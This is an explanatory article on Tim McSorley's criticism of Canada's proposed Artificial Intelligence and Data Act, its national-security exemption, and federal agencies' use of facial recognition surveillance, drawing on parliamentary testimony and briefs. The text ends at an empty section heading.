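# Tim McSorley on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, its national-security exemption and facial recognition surveillance

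## Who is Tim McSorley, and what was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act?

Tim McSorley is the national coordinator of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of about 45 Canadian organisations that watches how anti-terrorism and national-security measures affect civil liberties. He has spoken publicly, including before two committees of the House of Commons, about the use of artificial intelligence by federal police and intelligence agencies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian government's proposed general law on AI in the private sector. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which failed in January 2025.

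### McSorley and the coalition

McSorley studied journalism and political science at Concordia University in Montreal. According to ICLMG's *Staff* page, he coordinated the Media Co-op, a network of independent media, and the magazine *The Dominion*. He then coordinated Voices-Voix, a coalition that defended the right to dissent, and joined ICLMG in November 2016. In ICLMG's *Appointment of our new National Coordinator, Tim McSorley*, co-chair Dominique Peschard cited his experience running a coalition and his knowledge of national-security policy.

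He is also a senior fellow of the Centre for Free Expression at Toronto Metropolitan University. The Centre's *Tim McSorley* profile lists his priorities as accountability in national-security work, new forms of surveillance, profiling by religion, race or politics, and the use of secret evidence. On 2 June 2026, he testified for the Centre against Bill C-22, which would give police and intelligence agencies more access to data that electronic service providers hold (ICLMG, 2026). He argued that people need privacy to think, read and talk freely before they speak in public, so on this view surveillance damages free expression as well as privacy.

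ICLMG dates from 2002, just after Parliament passed Canada's first Anti-terrorism Act in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. McSorley described its origins in Inter Pares' *Defending civil liberties, defending democracy* (2025), an interview with one of the coalition's founding members. He said that surveillance tools, police powers and hostility to Muslims were all growing quickly. Aid organisations also feared that the new anti-terrorism laws would hamper humanitarian work abroad.

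That origin explains a membership that would be unusual for a digital-rights group. The groups listed in ICLMG's *Member organisations* include CARE Canada, Islamic Relief Canada, the Canadian Labour Congress, the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace, PEN Canada, the National Council of Canadian Muslims, the Canadian Council for Refugees and Amnesty International. Only a few members work mainly on information or privacy. The coalition takes no money from governments or political parties.

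ICLMG's mandate is to defend the rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, federal and provincial law, and international human-rights agreements when national-security measures threaten them. ICLMG (2022) told a Commons committee that it concentrates on federal activities. It also takes up individual cases. Before the 2019 federal election, McSorley described the coalition's current work in an interview with one of its members, the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). None of the work he named concerned AI. The coalition was opposing the deportation of Mohamed Harkat, a refugee, to Algeria and seeking a public inquiry into the extradition of the academic Hassan Diab to France. It was also studying Bill C-59, a large reform of national-security law.

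The coalition came to AI through its many years of work on surveillance. In 2005 it co-founded the International Campaign Against Mass Surveillance with the American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups, according to Statewatch's *International Campaign Against Mass Surveillance (ICAMS) launched*. In its *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023), ICLMG raised concerns about software that identifies people, sorts them by risk or tries to predict unlawful activity, and about the use of such software in immigration, border control, policing and intelligence.

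In the same brief, ICLMG told the committee that its expertise was "not specifically on consumer privacy protection" and that it would leave parts of the bill without comment. Bill C-27 was mostly about companies and their customers, but the coalition came to it with questions about the state. Much of its disagreement with AIDA stems from that mismatch.

### The agencies and the bodies that review them

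Four federal agencies recur in McSorley's argument. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, investigates federal crimes, including terrorism, and does local policing under contract in much of the country. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) controls the entry of people and goods at airports, ports and land crossings.

The other two are intelligence agencies. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) collects intelligence on threats such as terrorism and espionage and advises the government on them, but its officers do not have police powers of arrest. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government computer networks. Its chief manages it under a minister's direction, according to the statute published by the Department of Justice Canada. CSE had existed for decades without its own statute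 until the Anti-terrorism Act, which also prompted ICLMG's founding, gave it a legislative base, as the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *The Anti-Terrorism Act* explains.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is one of two outside bodies that can examine what these agencies do with technology. It reviews the activities of CSIS and CSE and the national-security work of any federal department, including that of the RCMP and CBSA. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary for Bill C-59*, it may make findings and recommendations on whether an agency obeyed the law and whether its use of its powers was reasonable and necessary. It cannot order an agency to stop using a tool, and agencies do not need its approval to adopt one.

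The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an independent officer of Parliament, oversees the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies handle personal information. According to the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's guide *What Does the Privacy Act (Canada) Apply To?*, the act applies to every "government institution" on its schedule, including the RCMP, CBSA and CSIS. The Commissioner can investigate these bodies and publish the results, but under the act can only recommend changes.

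In an example from ICLMG's 2022 brief, the Commissioner found that the RCMP had acted unlawfully in using Clearview AI, a company that matches photographs against faces collected from the web. The RCMP rejected the finding, arguing that it could not be held responsible for the lawfulness of another party's service. The coalition asked Parliament to give the Commissioner stronger enforcement powers over both public bodies and companies. Bill C-27 would have done so only for companies.

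### The three parts of Bill C-27

François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022. Most of it came from an earlier bill. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's summary for legislators, trace the privacy provisions to a bill of November 2020 that lapsed when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The government revised those provisions and added AIDA.

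The first part of the bill, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the main privacy rules for businesses, which dated from 2000. It kept consent as the legal basis for collecting, using and disclosing personal information, with a list of exceptions. People would have gained the right to have their data erased and to get an explanation of decisions that automated systems made about them. The Privacy Commissioner would have gained the power to issue binding orders to companies.

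The second part would have created a tribunal of three to six members, whom the cabinet would appoint on a minister's recommendation. The tribunal would have heard appeals from the Commissioner's decisions and imposed penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. Under the bill, the Commissioner could only recommend these penalties to the tribunal, although ICLMG's brief says at one point that the Commissioner could impose them.

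AIDA was the third part of the bill. According to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* page, the House of Commons passed the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). McSorley testified before the committee on 2 November 2023. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) recalled in a letter to the committee that he had already given members an overview of possible amendments on 3 October. He supplied the full text of the AIDA amendments only on 28 November, so the only complete version of AIDA that McSorley and the coalition could address was the one from June 2022.

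### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA as introduced was a law about trade. Its stated purposes were to set common requirements for AI systems in international and interprovincial commerce and to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm (quoted in Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*). Subsection 3(1) excluded government institutions, as defined in the *Privacy Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985). The RCMP, CBSA and CSIS would therefore have been exempt from AIDA because of the same status that makes them subject to Canada's public-sector privacy law. Subsection 3(2), the national-security exemption, went further and excluded products, services and activities under the direction or control of certain security bodies.

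For everyone else, the duties fell on whoever was "responsible" for an AI system, meaning anyone who designed it, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation in the course of interprovincial or international trade. A single product could therefore have several responsible parties, such as the developer and the company that ran the system for its customers.

A firm that sells employers in several provinces software for ranking job applicants, for example, would first have had to assess whether its product was a "high-impact system", the class to which the main duties applied. The bill did not define this class, leaving Cabinet to set the criteria later by regulation. The firm would then have applied those criteria to its product and kept a record of its reasons.

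If the software met the criteria, the firm would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate two kinds of risk, and then to monitor whether the measures worked. The bill defined both:

- "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to that person's property, or a financial loss that the person suffered.
- "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that treated an individual adversely, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. The definition left out systems whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantage.

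A firm that offered or operated a high-impact system would also have had to publish a plain-language description of it. The description would have covered how people used the system or were meant to use it, what decisions or predictions it made, and what the firm had done to reduce the risks. If using the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm", the responsible party would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. The bill also left the definition of "material harm" to regulations.

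ICLMG wrote in its 2023 brief that AIDA's regulatory framework would apply only to high-impact systems, which is right for the duties on risk, publication and notification but slightly too strong for the act as a whole. Every responsible party had to carry out the initial assessment, and anyone who processed anonymised data for an AI system had to have measures governing how they anonymised and used it. Separate criminal offences applied to any AI system. One covered building or using a system with illegally obtained personal information, and another covered making a system available when its use caused serious harm.

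AIDA would have been enforced by a minister designated by cabinet, or by the minister of industry if cabinet designated no one. In practice, this would probably have been the minister in charge of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted AIDA. The minister could appoint a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate to that person every power except making regulations. This commissioner would not have had the independence of the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament.

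Charland and colleagues describe the minister's powers as rising in steps. The minister could demand a company's records and, with reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules, order an audit at the company's expense. The minister could then order the company to address any issues raised in the audit report. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order those responsible to stop using or offering it. The minister could also make a company publish information about its compliance, though not confidential business information. Any of these orders would have had the force of a court order once filed in the Federal Court.

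A company that breached the bill's main duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, if convicted on the more serious form of charge. It could avoid conviction by showing that it had exercised due diligence. The bill also allowed for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, but left their design and amounts to regulation.

McSorley demands that the federal government ban its police and intelligence agencies from using facial recognition surveillance, which matches faces seen in public, at borders or online against a database to identify or track people. He also demanded that Parliament remove subsection 3(2) if it would not withdraw AIDA, so that the act would cover technology that companies make for national-security agencies.

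## Why does he want facial recognition surveillance banned, including at the border?

McSorley objects to facial recognition surveillance mainly because it lets the state check everyone in a crowd, or everyone with a photograph online, to find one person. He also argues that the technology makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, that the law hardly controls it, and that federal agencies have hidden their use of it. He raised the issue with the minister of public safety in 2020 and with a House of Commons committee in 2022.

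### The letter of July 2020

On 8 July 2020, McSorley and Laura Tribe, the executive director of the digital-rights group OpenMedia, wrote an open letter to Bill Blair, then public safety minister. In ICLMG's *Ban on use of facial recognition surveillance by federal law enforcement* (2020), they asked him to ban facial recognition surveillance by federal police and intelligence agencies, hold a public consultation on the technology as a whole, and bring in laws to regulate its use. Writing six weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, they argued that a government serious about ending racial disparities in policing should start with this ban. Another 29 organisations and 46 individuals endorsed the letter, according to ICLMG's *Canadian Government Must Ban Use of Facial Recognition by Federal Law Enforcement*.

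In an April 2022 brief, ICLMG described its position as a ban on certain forms of surveillance and a moratorium on other uses by federal agencies, and said it had written to Blair "to that effect". But in the letter, it asked the government to consult on those other uses and regulate them, without asking for a moratorium.

Neither document defines "facial recognition surveillance", so it is not always clear which uses the ban would cover. Some systems compare a face with images of one known person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Others search a database of many people to identify a face. Most of the coalition's examples are of this second kind, used live or afterwards on travellers at an airport, people crossing a public square, people online or activists at a protest. It is less clear whether the ban would stop an officer from comparing one suspect's photograph with police mugshots.

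A committee member later asked McSorley whether Blair had replied. He said the coalition had spoken with the director of policy in the minister's office, in what was "more of a listening session". It learned that the CBSA was not using real-time facial recognition then. The office could not share anything about CSIS and made no commitment to act.

### The case he made to Parliament

McSorley testified on 24 March 2022 before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI), which was studying facial recognition. He gave three reasons for concern, recorded in the committee's *Evidence* (2022): biased and inaccurate algorithms, mass surveillance without warrants, and weak regulation combined with secrecy. The brief that followed on 13 April added that limited uses of the technology tend to spread.

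He made three recommendations:

- The federal government should ban facial recognition surveillance immediately and consult on how to regulate the technology in general.
- It should then reform privacy law for both companies and public bodies to close the gaps on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their physical characteristics.
- The Privacy Commissioner should get stronger powers to enforce both sets of laws.

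In answer to questions, he also asked for independent review of surveillance tools before police adopt them, and for a government agency to keep a directory of the algorithmic and biometric tools that federal bodies use.

### How accurate is the technology?

ICLMG's best-known figure is that facial recognition falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces, a finding it attributed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It took this from a *New York Times* report, and the coalition's wording is too broad. In its final report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), ETHI summarised the NIST study as finding that *some* algorithms perform worse for certain groups. Among algorithms developed in the United States, false positives, in which a system matches two different people,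 were most common for Asian and African American faces. In American police photographs, they were most common for Indigenous people. False positives were also more common for women, children and the elderly.

So NIST did find bias, but its size depends on the algorithm. The ratio also doesn't show how common the errors are. A hundredfold gap could mean error rates of 0.001% and 0.1%, or of 0.5% and 50%.

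The brief's other striking figure is weaker. ICLMG wrote that, by the Detroit police's own 2020 statistics, facial recognition misidentified people 96% of the time. It cites a *Vice* article whose headline attributes the figure to the city's police chief. The brief does not give the number of searches or explain what counted as a misidentification. A search that returns a list of possible matches will return mostly wrong people even when the right person is on the list, so without those details the figure is poor evidence of the technology's accuracy in general.

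Alex LaPlante of Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, however, testified at the same hearing that the best systems can reach 99.9% accuracy and perform consistently across demographic groups, though in some cases false positive rates vary by factors of 10 to 100. Nestor Maslej of Stanford University later told ETHI that some of the top algorithms of 2017 had error rates of roughly 20% to 50% on certain tests. By 2021 none exceeded 3%, and the best had reached 0.1%.

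A police force's own system may be less accurate than the best one in a test. LaPlante said that many products are "black boxes" that outsiders cannot validate, and McSorley doubted that police would necessarily buy the most accurate one. Bias was still a concern in Britain in 2025–26. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised it with the government after a National Physical Laboratory report, dated December 2025, on facial recognition tests for the Home Office.

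Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a system scans enough people. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York, told ETHI that 99% accuracy at Heathrow Airport, which has about 100,000 passengers a day, would mean 100 misidentifications daily. The correct number is 1,000, and LaPlante's 99.9% would produce 100.

### Why better technology would not satisfy him

If facial recognition made no errors, McSorley could no longer argue that faulty matches lead police to innocent people, but he would still object to mass surveillance. To find one wanted person in a public square, even a perfectly accurate system has to examine every face that passes, and nearly all of those faces belong to people the police have no reason to suspect.

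He told ETHI that police must seek a judge's authorisation to watch individuals in public or online, but that the law leaves gaps on whether they need it to identify people by their faces. The coalition's brief adds that the Supreme Court has recognised a right to privacy even in public places. Warrants normally concern a particular person or place, so it is hard to see how a warrant could justify searching everyone who walks by. The argument about mass surveillance is therefore the strongest one for a ban rather than stricter rules.

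Part of the argument about bias would also still apply if the technology became more accurate. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that more accurate systems could be more dangerous, because police already watch some communities more closely than others. McSorley agreed. The databases can also carry over past injustices. ICLMG noted that mugshot collections include people who were acquitted or whose charges were dropped. A more accurate algorithm would match those people more reliably.

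The police disputed that they were conducting mass surveillance. Paul Boudreau, an acting deputy commissioner of the RCMP, told ETHI that the force did not use facial recognition for active surveillance or to capture mass protests. Gordon Sage, an RCMP director general, did not think that merely using the technology amounted to mass surveillance, even when it searched three billion images from public sources. Daniel Therrien, the former privacy commissioner, had no reason to doubt the RCMP's denial but found its account of when it used the technology rather ambiguous.

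Much of this disagreement depends on whether "mass" describes the people in front of a camera or the people in a database. Searching billions of photographs for one suspect puts everyone in them into what McPhail called a "perpetual police lineup", even though it doesn't follow a crowd. McSorley's argument covers both meanings, while the RCMP's denial mainly addresses the charge about cameras and crowds.

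### What the RCMP and CSIS kept from the public

The RCMP bought two licences for Clearview AI in October 2019 and used the service until July 2020, when the company left the Canadian market. The force at first denied using it, and McSorley told ETHI that the force had lied. Confusion inside the force could also explain the denial. Sage said that individual officers could obtain licences as they saw fit, and that the director general responsible at the time had not known of the purchase.

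In June 2021, Privacy Commissioner Therrien found this use unlawful under section 4 of the Privacy Act. The RCMP rejected the finding, saying that the section does not explicitly require a federal body to check whether a supplier has obeyed the law. Therrien agreed that the requirement was not explicit but considered it implicit. He argued that otherwise a federal body could hire a company to do what the body itself may not do. ETHI recommended that Parliament write the requirement into the act.

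The committee's best example of the technology's benefits also came from the RCMP. Sage said that the force had used Clearview in only three investigations, twice to identify victims and once to track a fugitive abroad. In one case, facial recognition helped find a sexually exploited child after traditional methods had failed for nine or ten years. If McSorley's ban covers searches of online photographs, as his criticism of Clearview suggests, it would rule out searches like this one. That is a serious drawback, and he did not discuss it in his testimony. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, partly answered it when she told ETHI that such benefits are real but that women and children also lose when privacy erodes.

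These three investigations made up little of the RCMP's use of Clearview. The Privacy Commissioner linked only 6% of the searches to identifying victims, and the RCMP did not account for about 85%. Sage explained that officers had been testing the tool with photographs of themselves and of celebrities.

IntelCenter, an American company, has attracted less attention. It offers facial recognition with a database of more than 700,000 images of people whom it associates with terrorism. McSorley told ETHI that it gathers images online, as Clearview does, and that nobody oversees how it decides whom to include. A false match could therefore bring an innocent person under suspicion of terrorism. ICLMG, citing an investigation by the news site *The Tyee*, wrote that the RCMP had bought the software for $20,000 without the internal report and approval that its policy requires for software costing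 more than $500. Officers also described the purchase in different ways, including as "photography services".

McSorley said that the police then used the database "to essentially identify those people as terrorists". Sage's account does not support this. Sage told the committee that the RCMP had acquired the software for an internal trial, had never used it in a national-security investigation, and had stopped using it in March 2018 when it learned that the software lacked approval. The case is good evidence of poor control over purchasing, but it does not show that the database harmed anyone in Canada.

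After the Clearview investigation, the RCMP set up a programme to assess the legal, ethical and privacy risks of new technologies before officers use them. By July 2022, officers had submitted 31 technologies to it. Sage had assured the committee that Clearview was the only facial recognition the RCMP had used. In a letter that July, the force corrected this testimony and disclosed that it used two other tools with facial recognition, Spotlight and Traffic Jam, to look for victims of trafficking and sexual exploitation. The programme had not yet evaluated either tool. This correction supports McSorley's complaint about secrecy better than anything in his testimony, because it came after the scandal, while Parliament was asking about the force's use of facial recognition.

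CSIS disclosed even less. McSorley said it had refused to confirm whether it used facial recognition at all, because it had no obligation to. ICLMG accepted that an intelligence agency may need to keep its current operations secret, but saw no reason for it to avoid a public debate about such a controversial technology.

All of this shows a need for disclosure and outside approval, but not necessarily for a ban, since a law could require a judge or the Privacy Commissioner to approve each use. McSorley's experience with the RCMP gives him some reason to doubt that agencies would follow such a law.

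### Has limited use spread?

ICLMG called the technology a "slippery slope" and pointed to Britain, where police were already using it at sports matches, street festivals and protests. Its use there has since grown, and Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) counts ten police forces that own live facial recognition and use it regularly. The British government has also held a consultation on a legal framework for using the technology "at significantly greater scale", according to a statement published by the UK Parliament.

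This supports the prediction in the coalition's brief about what would happen without public debate and regulation, but it complicates the remedy, because the British government is holding a debate and writing rules in order to expand the technology's use. The consultation McSorley wants could end the same way in Canada, which may be why he wants the ban first.

### The border

In 2016, the CBSA tested real-time facial recognition at Toronto's Pearson airport for six months. ICLMG, citing a 2021 article on the news site *BlogTO*, says the system compared the faces of nearly 3 million travellers with a database of 5,000 images. The agency gave little warning beyond a vague notice on its website.

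The pilot is the clearest Canadian example of what McSorley wants to ban. The CBSA scanned about 600 travellers for every image in its database. If the system had wrongly flagged one traveller in a thousand, it would have raised about 3,000 false alarms. The coalition learned little from Blair's office, which assured it that the CBSA was not using real-time recognition "at that moment" but did not mention the pilot a few years before.

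Travellers cannot easily refuse a scan when they need to cross a border. Tamir Israel, a lawyer with the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), told ETHI that people going through customs at Pearson may not realise they are being scanned. CIPPIC's 2020 report on the border describes the Primary Inspection Kiosk, a booth that uses facial recognition to automate customs and immigration processing.

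Israel also explained how facial recognition can feed automated risk scoring, one of the practices that worried ICLMG in its 2023 brief on Bill C-27. Under proposals in several parts of the world, a screen would scan a traveller's face and call up their digital profile, and gates would then direct them to a high-, medium- or low-security line. An error or bias in the profile could therefore affect the traveller even if the face match were perfect.

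The CBSA has since extended its use of facial recognition. In 2024, it announced ReportIn, an app for people who must report to the agency under immigration enforcement conditions, including some it has ordered to leave the country. The app uses facial recognition to confirm the user's identity and also records their location, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian border agency launching immigration app with facial recognition, AWS tech*. That year, the agency also sought bids worth $5 million to $25 million for facial recognition algorithms that it could test against those "currently in use", according to Biometric Update's *Canada to contract face biometrics for border app*.

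ReportIn shows why the missing definition matters. The app checks one known person, so a ban on scanning crowds would not affect it. But it also helps the agency track that person, which a broader ban might forbid. In *CBSA Border Surveillance*, the law professor Gideon Christian criticised the app on grounds close to McSorley's, raising concerns about racial bias, transparency and Amazon's part in storing data about vulnerable people.

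A Canadian ban would also be limited to Canadian agencies. In October 2025, the United States announced a rule requiring all foreigners, including Canadians, to take part in its facial biometrics programme at the border from 26 December, PAX News reported.

McSorley told ETHI that NSIRA was reviewing the security agencies' use of biometrics but might take years to publish. An NSIRA study that appears to be this review examined the CBSA, the immigration department and Transport Canada, along with the RCMP's supporting role. NSIRA acknowledged that identifying people by their biological characteristics raises privacy and human-rights concerns.

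### Parliament's answer and the government's

ETHI's report reached the House on 4 October 2022 with the support of all four parties on the committee, according to its chair (Kelly, in *Sixth Report of the Standing Committee on Access to Information*). Most witnesses had favoured a moratorium, particularly for police. Therrien opposed a complete moratorium and wanted a law that would allow facial recognition for narrow purposes, such as investigating serious crimes or finding missing children, and prohibit other uses.

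| | McSorley's proposal | ETHI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | An immediate ban | A law that defines acceptable uses and prohibits others, including mass surveillance |
| Other uses | Consultation, then regulation; the 2022 brief also mentions a moratorium | A moratorium while the government develops rules |
| Exceptions | None stated for surveillance | Use in consultation with the Privacy Commissioner or with a judge's authorisation |
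| Who is covered | Federal police and intelligence agencies | Federal police and Canadian industries; a committee of parliamentarians would study intelligence uses |

The committee's moratorium was broader than McSorley's ban because it included companies. But it was also easier to avoid, because a police force could have gone ahead after consulting the Privacy Commissioner, and the recommendation did not say the Commissioner had to agree. The separate call to prohibit mass surveillance came closer to what McSorley wanted, but it depended on future legislation.

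In its response, the Government of Canada said it "acknowledges" the call for a moratorium, but did not impose one. It pointed to the Privacy Act, which the justice department was reviewing, and said that the proposals for a modernised act would not prohibit specific technologies. That conflicts directly with McSorley's call for a ban. On mass surveillance, the government pointed to Bill C-27 and its plans to regulate high-impact AI systems, but AIDA would not have applied to the RCMP, the CBSA or CSIS.

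McSorley and ICLMG co-signed LEAF's June 2023 *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government's response to the ETHI Report*. The signatories argued that Canada could not keep waiting for changes to the Privacy Act and needed a moratorium now. They overstated one precedent, writing that the European Union had banned police use of facial recognition in public spaces in 2021. ICLMG's own brief had correctly described this as a European Parliament vote, with legislation still under consideration.

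In October 2024, ETHI member René Villemure said that there were still "no real regulations" on AI or facial recognition (openparliament.ca, 2024). Bill C-27, which included the legislation the government had offered in response to the committee, failed three months later.

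## Why did he want the national-security exemption struck out?

McSorley wanted Parliament to delete subsection 3(2) because it would have let companies build AI for Canada's military and intelligence agencies without checking it for harm or bias. He made this case to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) on 2 November 2023 (*Evidence, Number 094*, 2023). ICLMG had made it more fully in its September brief, which recommended striking the whole subsection (Recommendation 8). He also opposed two sections of the CPPA that would have let companies give personal information to the government on national-security grounds.

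### What the exemption covered

Subsection 3(2) took a "product, service or activity" out of AIDA if it was under the direction or control of any of these people:

- (a) the Minister of National Defence, who is responsible for the armed forces and the defence department
- (b) the Director of CSIS
- (c) the Chief of CSE
- (d) anyone else in charge of a federal or provincial department or agency whom cabinet added by regulation

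The list does not include the heads of the RCMP and the CBSA. Cabinet could have added them under paragraph (d) without a vote in Parliament, but until then AIDA would have applied to companies that sold AI to either agency. ICLMG's brief was unclear on this point. It named the RCMP, CBSA, CSIS and CSE as agencies whose technology AIDA should regulate, then described the subsection as exempting any private AI system under the direction or control of "the government".

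The exemption was in one respect broader than McSorley suggested. He called it an "open-ended list of national security agencies", but paragraph (d) does not mention national security, so Cabinet could have used it to exempt technology under the control of a health ministry.

The exemption also depended on who controlled a product, regardless of its purpose, so it would have covered software that ranked military recruits as well as software that selected targets. Branka Marijan, who researches military technology at the peace organisation Project Ploughshares, mentioned both uses when she told MPs that the defence department had no clear policy on which AI systems were allowed (openparliament.ca).

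### What deleting it would have changed

If Parliament had deleted only subsection 3(2), subsection 3(1) would still have exempted government institutions. CSIS and CSE could have built or used any AI system without duties under AIDA. The new duties would have fallen on their suppliers.

Sam Andrey, managing director of The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, told INDU that this arrangement was a double standard. The bill would regulate the companies that develop facial recognition for police but not the public servants who operate it. He acknowledged that extending the act to the public sector would be difficult. ICLMG thought the committee could not do so because the rules would not allow such an amendment at that stage. This may be why the coalition proposed no amendment to subsection 3(1), although that subsection mattered more to the agencies' own conduct.

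Suppose a company in Vancouver sells face-matching software to a national bank, the CBSA and CSIS. In November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed to define high-impact systems in the bill itself, with a list of uses that included identifying people from biometric information, unless they had consented to a check of their identity. The bank would have been using a high-impact system if it scanned its branches for known fraudsters, but not if it checked a consenting customer's face at login. The list also included helping peace officers enforce the law, which would probably have covered some of the CBSA's uses too, since the Criminal Code counts customs officers as peace officers when they enforce customs law.

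The table shows who would have had the main duties under the amended bill, based on the minister's letter and on Austin and colleagues' comparison of the two versions.

| Customer | The company's duties | The customer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Bank scanning for fraudsters | Assess foreseeable harms, test the measures against them, allow for human oversight, write an operating manual | Keep people overseeing the system, let users give feedback, stop the system and report to the AI commissioner if it causes serious harm |
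| CBSA | The same as for the bank | None, because of 3(1) |
| CSIS, buying the standard product | Probably the same as for the bank | None, because of 3(1) |
| CSIS, ordering a custom version | None, because of 3(2) | None, because of 3(1) |

The two CSIS rows differ because of the words "direction or control", which the bill did not define. If a company designs a product and sells it to many customers, it would be hard to argue that the CSIS director controls that product. It would be easier to argue this about a version the company builds to CSIS's specifications. Under the minister's amendments, a substantially changed system would have needed its own assessment, so the company could not have relied on the one it did for the bank. But subsection 3(2) would have removed the duty to do a new one.

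McSorley told the committee that companies could create tools for security agencies without any assessment for harm or bias. This is right about custom tools but doubtful about ordinary commercial products. Deleting the subsection would have fixed most, though perhaps not all, of the problem with custom tools. AIDA covered only international and interprovincial trade, so an Ottawa company that built a tool for CSIS in Ottawa might have argued that the act did not apply.

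### How he argued for deletion

McSorley began by saying that the agencies had been open about their interest in AI and their use of it for facial recognition, surveillance, border security and data analysis. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 testimony that CSIS would not even confirm whether it used facial recognition. The coalition's brief is more carefully worded, adding that the agencies had not revealed how they used AI or what they were doing to reduce the harm.

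He then said that no clear framework governed how agencies developed or used these tools. The federal government did have some rules, including the Privacy Act and the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy on AI in federal institutions. But neither is a law about AI, and Marijan's testimony supports his point as it applies to the military.

From this he concluded that AIDA should have filled the gap, but that subsection 3(2) instead created a "human rights and civil liberties black hole". ICLMG listed uses that worried it, including predicting terrorist activity, guiding autonomous weapons and sorting people by risk when they travel, immigrate or apply for jobs. McSorley told the committee that the brief contained specific examples of the harms, but it mostly names kinds of use and the rights they could threaten. Its section on the exemption does not describe a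 case in which a company's tool for CSIS, CSE or the military harmed someone. The secrecy of these agencies makes such cases hard to find, but the argument is still more about risk than known harm.

He also worried that the technology could spread if someone leaked it, stole it or sold it outside Canada. AIDA would have done little about theft, because its duties concerned the harm and bias that using a system could cause. A company could have assessed a surveillance tool thoroughly and still lost it to hackers, and an accurate tool would be useful to a government that wanted to track dissidents.

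Sales abroad are a better example, but AIDA already covered international trade. If a company built a tool for CSIS and then sold it elsewhere on its own account, the tool would arguably no longer be under the CSIS director's control, and the act would apply again. ICLMG expected the government to make a similar point about sales on the private market, and answered that this ignored the harm unregulated tools could do while the agencies themselves were using them. This answer is more convincing than the argument about leaks because it applies even if the technology never leaves the agency.

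ICLMG added in its brief that companies would eventually want to repackage exempt technology for civilian customers and would press the government to weaken the civilian rules. That is plausible, since a company that has already paid to develop a product has a reason to lobby against rules that would force a redesign, but ICLMG gave no example of this happening.

Other witnesses shared his main objection. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told INDU that the exclusions were dangerous because security institutions often use AI that they acquire from companies. Catherine Gribbin, a legal adviser at the Canadian Red Cross, called the exemptions for the defence minister, CSIS and CSE a "major concern" (openparliament.ca).

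### What reasons did the government give?

In a letter to INDU dated 28 November 2023, the minister explained why AIDA would not regulate the government's own use of AI, but gave no reason for subsection 3(2). The accompanying amendments did not change the subsection.

The letter gives two reasons for leaving government institutions out of the act. These institutions have stricter duties to protect human rights under the Charter than companies do, and the Treasury Board already directs how they use AI. Both reasons concern public bodies, so they do not explain why the act should also exempt the companies that supply those bodies.

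The minister made much the same argument about suppliers as McSorley had. He wrote that private companies develop and manage many of the systems that governments use in sensitive work, and that these companies should manage the risks before the systems reach the market. AIDA would therefore apply to high-impact systems that companies sold to police, courts or health authorities. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a company that supplies CSIS, whose work is at least as sensitive, and the minister did not say why it should not.

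Secrecy is probably the best argument for some kind of exemption. If AIDA had required the supplier of an intelligence tool to publish a plain-language description of it, people under surveillance could have used the description to avoid the tool. ISED officials could also have demanded records about secret systems.

But secrecy justifies only a narrower exemption than the one in the bill. Parliament could have kept the duties to assess and reduce risks, dropped the duty to publish, and had officials with security clearance check the results. Elsewhere in its brief, ICLMG made a similar proposal, in which an independent AI commissioner would send the minister confidential reports, with a public summary, and share those on national security with NSIRA and a committee of parliamentarians. It did not connect this proposal to subsection 3(2), which it wanted deleted entirely.

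### Was there really no independent oversight?

McSorley told INDU that AI systems under the exemption would face "absolutely no independent regulation or oversight". This is too strong, because NSIRA and the Privacy Commissioner's office can both examine what the agencies do with such systems. The Commissioner can open an investigation in a national-security matter without a complaint.

But these bodies do not do what McSorley wanted AIDA to do. NSIRA can only make recommendations, and it usually reviews a tool after an agency has begun using it, when the tool may already have flagged the wrong people. It reviews agencies and does not regulate the companies that design their software. AIDA would have applied to those companies, and the minister's amendments would have required them to assess a system before selling it. A review years later is a poor substitute, especially for people who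 never learn that a system misidentified them.

Deleting the subsection would still have left the companies that supply CSIS without an independent regulator. They would have come under AIDA's commissioner, whose lack of independence McSorley criticised in the same testimony.

### The UN's warning and the exemptions abroad

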